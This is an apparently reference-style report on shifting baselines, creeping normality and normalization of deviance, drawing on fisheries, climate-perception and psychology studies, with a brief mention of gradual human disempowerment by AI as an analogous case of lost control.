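# Shifting baselines and creeping normality in the gradual loss of control

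## What shifting baselines and creeping normality are

Shifting baselines and creeping normality are two related explanations of why people tolerate a long decline that they would have resisted if it had happened all at once. Both start from the observation that people tend to judge present conditions against the recent past. The earlier or expected condition that a person or organization uses for this comparison is called a baseline. If the baseline falls as conditions worsen, each year seems about as good as expected, and nobody judges the total loss.

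In *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), an interview published online by the marine conservation group Oceana, the British environmental writer George Monbiot describes officials who compare today's North Sea fish stocks with those of 1970 and conclude that the sea has almost returned to its natural condition. But by 1970 mechanized fleets had been fishing there for about a century. (Monbiot says over a hundred years; Pauly, a fisheries biologist, dates the first trawler around England to 1880.) An official who reports a recovery to the 1970 level may be correct, but 1970 is the wrong year to use as a measure of the sea's natural condition. Pauly makes the same complaint about the United States, where rebuilding targets usually refer to the 1980s, when large foreign fleets fished along the coast and some stocks had already collapsed.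 Both men campaign for restoring the sea, and they give no stock figures in the interview, so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

### Where the terms come from

Pauly named shifting baseline syndrome in a 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He told Oceana that he wrote it quickly because an editor at *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* had a page to fill after another author did not deliver. The essay argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as natural and measures later losses from there. When those scientists retire, their successors start from a lower baseline. Shifting baseline syndrome is therefore a change in what people consider normal, caused by the loss of knowledge about earlier conditions. It can take the form of generational amnesia, in which younger or newer people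 never learn what conditions were like before them. It can also take the form of personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change believe that things were always as they are now.

The "anecdotes" in Pauly's title are old reports of bigger fish and fuller nets. He points out that astronomers use Sumerian and Chinese records of eclipses, while fisheries scientists dismiss comparable records of fish. A profession can therefore lose knowledge that may still be in an archive, by not counting the records as data.

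The origin of the term "creeping normality" is less certain. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized it as "creeping normalcy" in his book *Collapse* (2005), but he had used the phrase two years earlier in a lecture, where he credited it to politicians. In that lecture, *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), Diamond sorts group failures into four kinds: a group may not anticipate a problem, may not perceive it once it has arrived, may not try to solve it, or may try and fail. He places creeping normalcy under the failure to perceive.

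Diamond's account combines two mechanisms that can operate separately. The first is noise, because temperatures vary by several degrees from one summer to the next, and a slow warming trend therefore takes a long time to show, even to someone with a perfect memory and a thermometer. The second is a change in people's standards. Diamond argues that because each year is only slightly worse than the last, people's idea of what is normal gradually shifts too, and decades may pass before someone suddenly realizes how much better things used to be. This shift would hide a decline even if the decline were perfectly smooth.

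Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), a course outline of chapter 14 of *Collapse*, lists two reasons for failing to perceive a problem besides a slow trend hidden by noise. Neither requires a shifting baseline, so a society can miss a decline without having got used to it. The first reason is that the origins of some problems are invisible. Lush vegetation on the Pacific island of Mangareva kept its first farmers from seeing that the soil held few nutrients. The second is that some managers are too far away. Diamond suggests that executives in Seattle, whose company was the largest private landowner in Montana in 2003, might not have known about the weeds in the company's forests.

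Diamond's best-known example is Easter Island. In 1995 he asked what the islanders were thinking when they cut down the last palm tree. He answered that the forest had vanished over decades, so no single felling looked like a catastrophe. The magazine that published his question later ran a piece titled *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*. The history is disputed, so the example is weak evidence.

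In this report, creeping normality means accepting a large change because it came in steps too small to provoke objection. This is somewhat broader than Diamond's use, since it includes cases where a person notices each step and still lets it pass.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related idea by studying an organization. She went to the National Archives expecting to find that NASA managers had knowingly broken the rules before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. Instead, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that the agency had consistently followed its own decision procedure and had come to regard a known problem with the rubber seals in its booster rockets as an acceptable risk. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, popularized the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an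 organization comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. NASA came to accept more risk without anyone having to forget the problem. The engineers knew about the seals and warned about them in the hours before the launch.

### The boiling frog

Most people meet these ideas through a story about a frog. In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but one put into cool water that is slowly heated stays there until it dies. Speakers have used the story to warn against détente with the Soviet Union, the collapse of civilization, climate change and the erosion of civil liberties.

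Real frogs do not behave this way. A frog that lands in boiling water dies. When the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs slowly in 1869, he found that an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C, and that only a frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. But Heinzmann in 1872 and Fratscher in 1875 reported that normal frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough. Heinzmann warmed his by a little under 0.2 °C a minute, and Fratscher by about 0.12 to 0.13 °C.

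*Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020) reports an experiment that comes close to settling whether frogs stay put when heated slowly. The researchers heated young bullfrogs one at a time, starting from about 20 °C, in a dry metal container with a half-open lid that the frog could easily push aside. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, just below the 36.8 °C average at which other hydrated frogs in the study lost the ability to right themselves. Heating rates varied from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute and had no detectable effect on the temperature at which the frogs got out. Of 15 frogs dried to 80% of their hydrated weight, 8 stayed in the container and died, so severe dehydration, rather than slow heating, seems to have kept them there.

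This does not refute every old report, because the container held no water and the slowest heating matched Heinzmann's rate but not Fratscher's. Still, Guevara-Molina and colleagues infer that the frogs left because they had reached a level of heat they perceived as stressful. An animal that responds to the level of heat, however fast it rises, is hard to boil gradually. The frog results do not show whether people have a similar fixed limit for the condition of their seas or their governments.

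### Two declines in people's control

Monbiot told Oceana that he uses shifting baselines to explain why people accept despotism and the erosion of democracy: "you normalize whatever surrounds you." He offers this as an analogy, and evidence about voters may or may not support it.

The political decline he has in mind is close to what political scientists call democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions, rules and norms by an elected government. Such a government holds office lawfully and may target one court, one broadcaster or one electoral rule at a time. Citizens often can't point to a single day when democracy ended.

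Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over society as AI systems replace them one function at a time, without a sudden takeover. Its proponents reason that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people, and that this protection weakens as people become less necessary.

In both cases, people stand to lose control, meaning here the ability to direct or correct the institutions and systems that govern their lives. The puzzle in both is why people acquiesce, which here means that there is no effective public resistance, whether from approval, indifference, uncertainty, fear or inability.

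### Four meanings of "getting used to it"

"They got used to it" can describe at least four different conditions, so it doesn't by itself explain why people acquiesce. A hypothetical fishing town whose catches have shrunk for forty years can serve as an example.

- Some people do not know that conditions changed. A deckhand of twenty has only ever seen small catches and has nothing to compare them with.
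- Some know, but no longer find the condition unusual. The deckhand's grandfather remembers the big catches perfectly well. A poor day has simply stopped being news, and he no longer mentions it.
- Some judge the condition acceptable. A fisheries manager has the old records on her desk, sees the whole decline, and decides that the present stock is good enough.
- Some dislike the condition and do not act. The skipper of the next boat is furious about it, and also sure that a protest would cost him a day's fishing and change nothing.

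An outsider would see the same quiet town in all four cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask people what catches were like forty years ago, how often the subject comes up, whether the present state is all right, and what they would do about it if they thought others would join them. The remedies also differ. Old logbooks might stir the deckhand, but the skipper would learn nothing new from them.

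The grandfather's silence reflects a loss of remarkability, which is how much comment a condition provokes, as distinct from how much harm or distress it causes. A condition can lose its remarkability and still hurt people as much as before. Acclimatization is a looser term for any weakening of reaction to a bad condition through repeated or gradual exposure. It applies to the grandfather and to a manager whose standards have slipped over the years, but not to the skipper, whose reaction has not weakened. The four conditions may also reinforce one another. If the grandfather stops talking about the old catches, the deckhand has one less chance to learn of them.

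The skipper's case is easy to overlook because it involves no change of mind. Diamond treats it as a separate failure, in which a society perceives a problem and does not try to solve it, and he traces it largely to clashing interests. A few people make large, certain and immediate profits from the problem, while each of the many people it harms would gain only a little from solving it, uncertainly and much later. In Montana, his example, mining companies typically dumped waste containing copper and arsenic straight into rivers and ponds until 1971. The state then passed a law requiring them to clean up, but companies found they could extract the valuable ore and declare bankruptcy before they had to pay for the cleanup. Diamond puts the cost to the public in the billions of dollars, which Montanans could have faced even if they had remembered the clean rivers perfectly.

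### A model of a moving baseline

A little arithmetic shows what a moving baseline can do. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from no study.

Suppose that conditions start at 100 on some scale and fall by *r* points a year. People's baseline also starts at 100. Each year the baseline first closes a fraction *a* of its gap to present conditions, then conditions fall again, and people compare the two. They object when the gap exceeds *k*. If g(t) is the gap in year *t*, then

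g(t) = (1 − a) × g(t − 1) + r, with g(0) = 0,

which works out to

g(t) = (r / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^t).

As the years pass, the last bracket approaches 1 and the gap approaches r/a. At that size, the baseline drops each year by as much as conditions do, so the gap stops growing even though conditions keep declining.

Take a = 0.25 and k = 5. The table gives the gap that people see.

| Year | Fall of 1 point a year, moving baseline | Fall of 2 points a year, moving baseline | Fall of 1 point a year, fixed baseline |
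|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 50 |

If the level falls by 1 point a year, the gap between it and the shifting baseline settles at 4 points, and people never object, even though the level has fallen 50 points after 50 years. If it falls by 2 points a year, the gap would eventually settle at 8 points, but it crosses the threshold for objection in year 4, when the level has fallen only 8 points in total. With a fixed baseline, people notice even the slower fall in year 6.

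Whether people object depends on how fast conditions change relative to how fast people adjust. If the decline is slower than *a* times *k*, here 1.25 points a year, they never object, however large the total loss. Slower adjustment has the same effect as a faster decline. If *a* were 0.1, the gap from the fall of 1 point a year would settle at 10 points, and people would object in year 7. The hydrated bullfrogs responded only to the level of heat, as if *a* were zero.

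In the model, people also object to a sudden loss for only a limited time. If conditions drop by 10 points at once and then hold steady, the gap is 10 in the first year, then 7.5, 5.6 and 4.2. People object for the first three years, after which the new state is normal enough that they stop, so an opposition that needs four years to organize is too late.

The model includes three of the four kinds of "getting used to it". Not knowing about earlier conditions and no longer finding present ones unusual both lower the baseline, so they belong in *a*. Coming to judge a given shortfall acceptable raises *k*. The model leaves out the fourth, disliking the condition without acting, because in the model people object as soon as the gap passes *k*. It also leaves out Diamond's noise. Ups and downs of a few points can hide a trend of 1 point a year, but a single bad year could also push a settled gap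 of 4 past *k*. If the next year were good, the people who had objected would look like alarmists.

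## Forgetting earlier conditions, across generations and within one life

Pauly's argument was about the numbers that fisheries managers use. To estimate the losses from fishing, or how far a stock should recover, a scientist must choose a starting point. In the sequence Pauly described, a stock declines, the people who knew it when it was larger retire or die, their records go unused, and the remaining scientists set recovery targets based on what they have seen themselves.

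Successive generations can overlook most of a decline without anyone lying or miscounting. Suppose a fish stock halves during each of three successive careers. Each generation of scientists correctly reports a 50% loss, but by the end of the third career, seven-eighths of the original stock is gone.

The last step happened at the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration objectives for it using data from the previous ten years. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* criticizes the committee for ignoring two centuries of loss and for not considering whether to restore the fish communities. Using a recent baseline doesn't show that officials had forgotten the older one. They may have known the history and preferred recent figures because those were easier to compare.

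Others had noticed the pattern long before Pauly named it. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent. In 1903 he looked at fishers' answers on whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off, and remarked on how evenly opinion changed from the younger men to the older.

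### What old and young fishers report

A century later, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested the idea quantitatively in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in a part of Mexico where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. When asked which species and fishing places had once been plentiful but no longer were, old fishers listed five times as many species and four times as many places as young fishers did. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

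These gaps are large, but fishers with perfect memories would produce gaps too. A man who has fished for fifty years has had more time to watch species disappear than a man who has fished for five. He has also fished on more days, so his best catch would probably be larger even if fish stocks had never changed. It is more telling that few young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common, although people who remembered them were still alive. The young fishers weren't there to see the big grouper, but they could have heard about them.

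*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* partly avoids the problem of unequal career lengths by comparing fishers' estimates of the decline since the same year, 1970. Older fishers still tended to report a larger decrease than younger ones.

In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers (who haul nets in from the shore) recognized a shark species as overexploited, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners believed the shark was naturally rare, which gave them no reason to ask for its return.

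Experience explains only part of the variation in how many depleted species fishers name, however. In *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species and veterans 5.4, but years of experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation. No veterans said that bottom-dwelling species had all escaped decline, compared with 46% of novices and 40% of the experienced middle group.

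### Telling forgetting from other errors

A difference between older and younger people's accounts of the past doesn't by itself show that anyone has forgotten anything, because the older people may be wrong about their youth. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009) therefore set two requirements for a finding of shifting baseline syndrome. Independent evidence must show that conditions changed, and researchers must check people's perceptions against that evidence. The same requirements would apply to a claim that citizens have forgotten a freer press, or that staff have forgotten how an office worked before AI.

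Papworth and colleagues used the conditions to separate two forms of the syndrome from two errors that resemble it.

| Explanation | What happened to conditions | What people believe |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | They changed | Older people know of the change; younger people judge by their own years and do not |
| Personal amnesia | They changed | People who lived through the change think the past was like the present |
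| Change blindness | They changed | People failed to notice some or all of the change |
| Memory illusion | They changed little, or in another way | People remember a change that did not happen, or misremember its size or timing |

Most earlier evidence for generational amnesia was inconclusive because researchers had compared age groups without checking their answers against measurements. If old fishers exaggerate and young fishers report accurately, their interviews show the same pattern that generational amnesia would produce. The steep decline in the Gulf of California makes it unlikely that the pattern there is entirely an illusion of memory, though any one man's account of his best day could still be wrong.

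In the most informative of their three case studies, Papworth and colleagues asked 50 residents of a Yorkshire village to name the most common birds in the present and in an earlier period. Eighteen of them (36%) named the same three birds for both. If bird counts show that the most common species had changed, those 18 people showed personal amnesia, meaning that they wrongly remembered the past as being like the present.

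But the sample was small and came from one village. Someone with only a hazy memory might have repeated the first answer to get through the second question. The answer also fits change blindness, since a resident who never noticed the birds changing could not have forgotten the change. To distinguish forgetting from change blindness, researchers would need to have asked the same people years earlier.

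### How often studies find the syndrome

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people of different ages or experience perceive their environment. Older people held the higher baseline on 55 measures, younger people did on 9, and the results were unclear on 13. Soga and Gaston leave out the unclear results and put the share for older people at 86% (55 of 64). Counting the unclear results, the share is 71%.

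Their method counts the direction of each result and ignores its size and statistical significance, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one. The sizes vary widely. In one Alaskan study they cite, the share of people who saw water quality and supply getting worse was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older, while other studies found almost no difference.

Older people held the higher baseline on 22 of 23 measures of depleted natural resources, mostly fish, but on only 24 of 42 measures of climate. Soga and Gaston suggest that publication bias may explain part of this difference. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age effect, and those who found none may not have published, so the near-unanimous fisheries results may overstate how consistent the effect is.

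Two further gaps matter more for claims about society as a whole. First, most of the studies had no detailed record of past conditions at their sites, so they did not fully meet the test that Papworth and colleagues had set fifteen years before. Soga and Gaston still think memory illusion is unlikely to explain much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was degrading. Second, every study surveyed people of different ages at a single time, and none followed the same population for years to see whether its baseline fell. A young fisher who names few lost species today might name a dozen at sixty.

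Comparing age groups is also a poor way to detect personal amnesia. Old people who have forgotten the earlier state will give the same answers as the young, but so will old people who remember it and have taught the young everything. Only an independent record can show which happened.

Alleway and colleagues also cite a study in which shifting baselines had little or no influence on how people perceived change. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) studied perceptions of bird population targets on UK nature reserves. Reserve managers presumably have bird counts to consult, which may have limited the effect. Alleway and colleagues also say that evidence is still lacking on why whole groups' baselines shift and why the shift can go unnoticed.

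*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that the young forget and the old remember. It compares survey answers with official records for Qunli New Town in Harbin, China, which developers had built over a mostly rural district with a large marsh. The records showed a decline followed by a recovery. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. The researchers asked 1,018 people online how green space, water quality and the number of fish species had changed.

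Most respondents were right about all three. Age did not predict how much people knew about past conditions, but the year they first came to know the place did. The researchers estimated that each year's delay was associated with about 2.4% fewer correct answers about the earlier state, which compounds to roughly 38% fewer over twenty years. Age and experience rise together in a fishing village, so researchers can easily mistake one for the other, but in a new town full of migrants, a sixty-year-old may have arrived recently. An apparent difference between generations may therefore be a difference in exposure, and an institution with high staff turnover could lose its knowledge much faster than a family does.

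Gao and colleagues also found what they classify as personal amnesia, in which people forget changes they lived through. Respondents tended to say that conditions had simply improved, even those who had known the area before the recovery began in 2009 and could have seen the decline. This matters for setting targets, because someone who remembers only the rise from 34 species to 64 may think the river has fully recovered, although it once held 79.

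When respondents explained their uncertainty, 34% said they were newcomers and 32% said they paid little attention to nature on their visits. Only 16% said they had forgotten something they once knew. Forgetting looks like the smaller problem here, but the figure may be too low, since people with personal amnesia are by definition unaware of it. Another limitation is that the benchmark came from official documents, which Gao and colleagues call limited and relatively simple.

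### Where the process can stop

Each step in Pauly's sequence depends on knowledge not being passed on, and written records are the most obvious way to preserve it. In *Historical declines of goliath grouper populations in South Florida, USA*, McClenachan (2009) used sources including newspaper accounts of landings from 1923 to 1977. The average number of goliath grouper that people displayed per fishing trip had fallen by 86% before 1979. McClenachan concluded that recent increases were not a significant recovery, which nobody could have judged from recent counts alone.

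Historical records help only if people use them. In eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed snapper catches for up to 60 years before the start of the existing assessment. Alleway and colleagues report that managers then moved the start of the stock model back and added the old catch rates. They say that scientists more often question the reliability of old records or leave them out because they don't fit the format of current models.

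Written records used to correct for shifting baselines can also be distorted by them, because the writers judged events against their own experience. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares several centuries of written accounts of climate extremes with natural evidence that did not depend on human observers. The written accounts overstated or understated the severity of events in ways related to earlier, similar events. Writers also tended to record anomalies and leave out normal years. A chronicler who had lived through three droughts might have barely mentioned the fourth, and a historian relying on that record would then adopt the chronicler's sense of what was normal.

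Long series of measurements avoid this problem, because a thermometer gives the same reading whether or not the person reading it is used to the heat. But a series often starts after the damage has begun, as one for North Sea fish did in 1970.

Talk between generations is, in principle, a simple way to prevent generational amnesia. If an old fisher tells a young one how much he used to catch, the young one gains a baseline from before his time. The fishing studies suggest that this often fails even when the knowledge is close at hand. In Arraial do Cabo, beginners who did not know about the shark fished from the same place as men who did. One reason, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues note, is that younger people may stop believing stories of past abundance. In Harbin, people who got local environmental information from relatives or friends did not score detectably higher, although the survey recorded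 only whether they used that source, not what they heard.

Talking to older people does not help against personal amnesia, because they are the ones who have forgotten. An old resident who believes the river was always like this will sincerely tell her grandson so. Because her account matches his own experience, he will probably be harder to persuade that it has changed than if she had said nothing. Asking more old people will not help if they have all adjusted in the same way. Correcting the mistake takes evidence that did not change with their memories, such as a dated photograph, a measurement or a letter written at the time. Personal amnesia does not need a lifetime to develop if people can adjust to new conditions within a few years.

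Some memories seem to last. A 69-year-old cleaner in Harbin described the wild duck eggs her husband used to collect from the old swamp, and how much better they tasted than eggs from farmed ducks. Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that memories tied to several senses or to emotion may preserve an accurate picture of the past. Giving people information may work less well, as Soga and Gaston warn that its effect is often limited and short-lived. They regard restoring a place, so that people can experience a better state themselves, as the most direct remedy.

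Restoration requires a choice of which past to restore, and people can disagree about that choice even when they have good records. If historians agree on how many fish the North Sea held in 1880 and in 1970, fishers, conservationists and coastal towns can accept both figures and still disagree about what state the sea should be restored to. Alleway and colleagues object to baselines that depict a pristine landscape without people. Colonial governments used such depictions to justify taking land from Indigenous communities, whom they cast as primitive or destructive. In most cases, species were lost after land that those communities had used sustainably was seized and used more intensively. People can also become so used to an animal's absence that they treat its recovery as an invasion.

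## How fast worsening conditions stop seeming unusual

People can get used to a change without forgetting what came before it. A commuter whose train was punctual ten years ago but now runs twenty minutes late most days may remember the old service well. She sensibly plans for the delay by leaving home earlier, and she no longer mentions it at work.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The late train has become normal only in the first sense, and the commuter who expects it is just forecasting well. But if people complain mainly when something surprises them, they will stay quiet about bad conditions they have come to expect, even though they like them no better than before. Some of the best evidence on how quickly this happens comes from what Americans wrote about the weather.

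### Two billion tweets

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how remarkable people found the weather by counting, for each county and week, the Twitter posts that contained weather words. They drew on 2.18 billion posts from 12.8 million users, sent from March 2014 to November 2016 and tagged with a location in the continental United States.

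The researchers had less than three years of tweets, too short a record to show people getting used to changes over a decade, so they compared counties with different temperature histories. For each county, they averaged the temperature in each week of the year from 1981 to 1990, then calculated how far the same week had departed from that average in each of the previous 15 years. If two counties had an equally warm early March, but only one had been having them for years, a difference in how much people tweeted about it could reflect what they were used to. The researchers also adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, regional seasons, nationwide trends and permanent differences between counties.

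People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but recent years affected what they found unusual. In counties that had warmed over the previous five years, people said less about warm weeks and more about cold ones. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C below the 1981–1990 average drew extra comment at first, but no extra comment after more than five consecutive years of such weather. Comment on hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though there were fewer data for these and the estimate is less precise. When the researchers added hot weeks without high humidity, the initial effect shrank and the margins of error grew large.

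From the cold-weather results, Moore and colleagues derived the baseline that people seemed to be using in year *y*:

B(y) = w₂ × T(y − 2) + w₃ × T(y − 3) + … + w₈ × T(y − 8)

Here T(y − k) is how far the temperature *k* years earlier departed from the 1981–1990 average, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Each weight reflects how much that year's weather reduced people's reaction to present weather. The baseline therefore comes from weather between two and eight years ago, and the weather two to four years ago counts most.

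Under a steady trend, the gap between this baseline and the present stops growing, as it does at r/a in the simpler model. The baseline would be five years old on average if all seven years counted equally, but it is somewhat younger because the recent ones count more. In a place that warmed by an illustrative 0.05 °C a year, the gap would therefore never exceed about 0.25 °C.

Moore and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on 40 climate simulations of the 21st century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming was very large relative to the 1981–2010 average but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected.

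Five years is a long time in recent AI development, but it is much shorter than a human generation, so younger people replacing older ones can't explain most of this. Personal amnesia might explain some of it, because we can't tell from the tweets whether people who stopped commenting remembered the old weather. The data also follow counties, not individuals, so some of the people who didn't find a county's weather strange may have moved there after it changed.

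### Silence without relief

People might stop talking about hot weeks because heat bothers them less once they have bought air conditioners or moved their outdoor work to the early morning. To test this, Moore and colleagues examined the mood of tweets that contained no weather words, using two methods that score text for positive and negative language. Earlier research had found that people's posts become more negative at very high and very low temperatures, whatever they are writing about.

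Mood worsened in unusually cold weeks when temperatures were already low, and in unusually hot weeks when it was already hot and humid. It was still worse after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after Americans had stopped commenting on the temperature. The researchers found no evidence that people had adapted over the 15 years they examined, though people had come to expect such weather more.

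Officials who judged by the volume of comment would have missed this, and so would neighbors deciding whether their own discomfort was worth mentioning.

Tweeting about the heat is different from demanding government action, and someone who has stopped tweeting about it may still vote for a candidate who promises to cut emissions. People who post with their location switched on are also not representative of voters. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been relative to its moving baseline, even after accounting for its total warming. They describe this as an initial result and say that the link to support for climate policy needs further work.

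News coverage may also have contributed. Judging by a sample, media organizations wrote less than 5% of the tweets, so their own tweets can't explain the whole pattern. But if editors lost interest in warm winters, their readers may have had fewer prompts to mention them.

The findings cover only ordinary temperatures. Moore and colleagues think people may find it harder to get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods, because these do more damage and attract more attention.

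### Why a slow trend is hard to see even on a graph

People could also comment less because they never noticed that the climate was changing. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, cite a survey of Floridians, many of whom could not detect a five-year rise in temperature. Respondents' beliefs and party affiliation influenced their sense of risk more than the actual temperature did. The researchers' own experiments showed people eighty years of data at once, so participants did not have to rely on memory.

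Liu and colleagues recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town where people skated on the lake in winter. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those winters. The researchers built the graphs in matched pairs, so that both series were equally strongly correlated with time.

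People who saw the lake graph rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports this difference as 0.40 standard deviations, a modest effect. The lake group also thought the town's temperature had changed more (7.3 compared with 6.6), although only the other group had seen any temperatures.

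The difference remained when a trend line was drawn through the temperatures, so the temperature group had probably not just missed the slope. It also appeared when the records came from five real lakes instead of an invented town, with ratings of 7.76 for freezing and 6.71 for temperature.

In a second experiment, with 398 people, Liu and colleagues asked whether the graph contained a changepoint, which they defined as a point that departs markedly from the usual pattern. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. People who reported a changepoint also rated the impact higher, at 7.65 against 6.7 for everyone else. Neither kind of graph contained a changepoint, because the researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change.

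To explain the illusion, they built a statistical model of someone searching a record for the date of a change. In slightly simplified notation:

P(change after year i | data) ∝ P(change after year i) × P(x₁ … xᵢ | θ₁) × P(xᵢ₊₁ … x_N | θ₂)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability given to a change in that year before looking at the data, which the researchers made the same for every year. The other two terms measure how well one setting, θ₁, fits the data up to year *i*, and how well a different setting, θ₂, fits the data after it. A year gets a high probability if splitting the record there lets each setting fit its part well.

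For the lake, θ is the chance that it freezes in a given winter. For temperatures, θ is the average. The temperature model also includes a variance, which is the same before and after the change. It measures the ordinary ups and downs around the average, which hide a slow trend.

Suppose winter temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Under the model's normal distribution, a winter 1 °C above the average is about 88% as likely as one exactly on it, so a mild winter is little reason to think the average has moved. If the standard deviation were 0.5 °C, the figure would be 14%, and the same winter would be much stronger evidence of a change. The lake record has no separate parameter for year-to-year variation. If the lake used to freeze in 95% of winters, the chance of three open winters in a row would be 1 in 8,000, and a fall in the chance of freezing would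 quickly become the better explanation.

Liu and colleagues tested this account by giving the model a variance 2.6 times lower than the true one, and it then picked out dates of change in the temperature data more sharply. This result provides a mechanism for the role of noise in Diamond's account of creeping normalcy.

As written, however, the model's formula divides the probability among possible dates for one sudden change and does not include a gradual trend. So it can explain why a particular year stands out in the lake record, but it cannot predict whether people would still see a jump if they seriously considered that there might not be one.

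Feelings about the lake may also contribute, since losing a skating season is sadder than a rise in average temperature. In another experiment, with 200 people, the researchers kept the yes-or-no data the same but replaced the labels about freezing with "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". The freezing labels, which were more emotional, explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear, but both sets of labels produced similar ratings when it was clear.

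### Yes-or-no indicators as a remedy

Liu and colleagues recommend telling people when conditions cross a clear threshold, rather than only warning them of a gradual change. A town could report each summer whether its river was safe for swimming. A civic group could publish a list of court orders showing whether the government obeyed each one by the deadline.

The main attraction of a threshold is that people can write it down in advance and still apply the same test twenty years later.

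But the illusion can mislead people about the cause. A resident who believes that the lake suddenly stopped freezing in 1985 may look for something that happened that year, when the cause was decades of slow warming. Communicators can limit this confusion by publishing the continuous data alongside the yes-or-no record.

A single threshold also covers only part of a decline. A lake can warm for decades and still freeze every winter, so the indicator would give no early warning. Once the lake never freezes, the indicator would also miss further warming. Several thresholds at different levels would cover more of the range, if someone sets them before conditions get bad.

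The experiments also provide little evidence of how long the effect would last. Participants saw the whole record in one sitting of about two minutes, whereas people in a real town would live through it one winter at a time. Liu and colleagues measured ratings of impact but not willingness to act, and they did not establish whether people would be slower to get used to a lake that had stopped freezing. Americans quickly stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, so the third ice-free winter might attract much less attention than the first.

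### When bad cases become common

It is easy to tell whether a lake is frozen, but harder to tell whether a minister who criticized a judge was threatening her. People's answers to borderline questions like the second may depend on what other cases they have seen lately.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same thing happened when participants judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed scientific studies were ethical.

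In this result, people widen their idea of a problem as it becomes rarer, so they may not notice that things have improved. If it applied to politics, citizens of a country with fewer and fewer abuses would start objecting to smaller ones, which is the opposite of acquiescence.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is the relevant one for worsening conditions. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, as serious abuses become common, people may stop counting borderline ones as abuses. But the experiment involved only 22 students, and the color of a dot doesn't affect anyone.

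The main experiments give the analogy some indirect support. When blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, purple dots rose from 50% to 94%, and the students became less willing to call a borderline dot purple, the color that had become common. But they were looking for blue dots and had not been asked to watch for purple ones.

Albrecht and Spektor describe one influential explanation, range–frequency theory, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. Under this theory, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among recent items. A bluish-purple dot is one of the bluest in a run of purple dots but one of the least blue in a run of blue ones. Similarly, a minister's insult to a judge might stand out in a quiet year but look mild in one when other ministers ignore court rulings.

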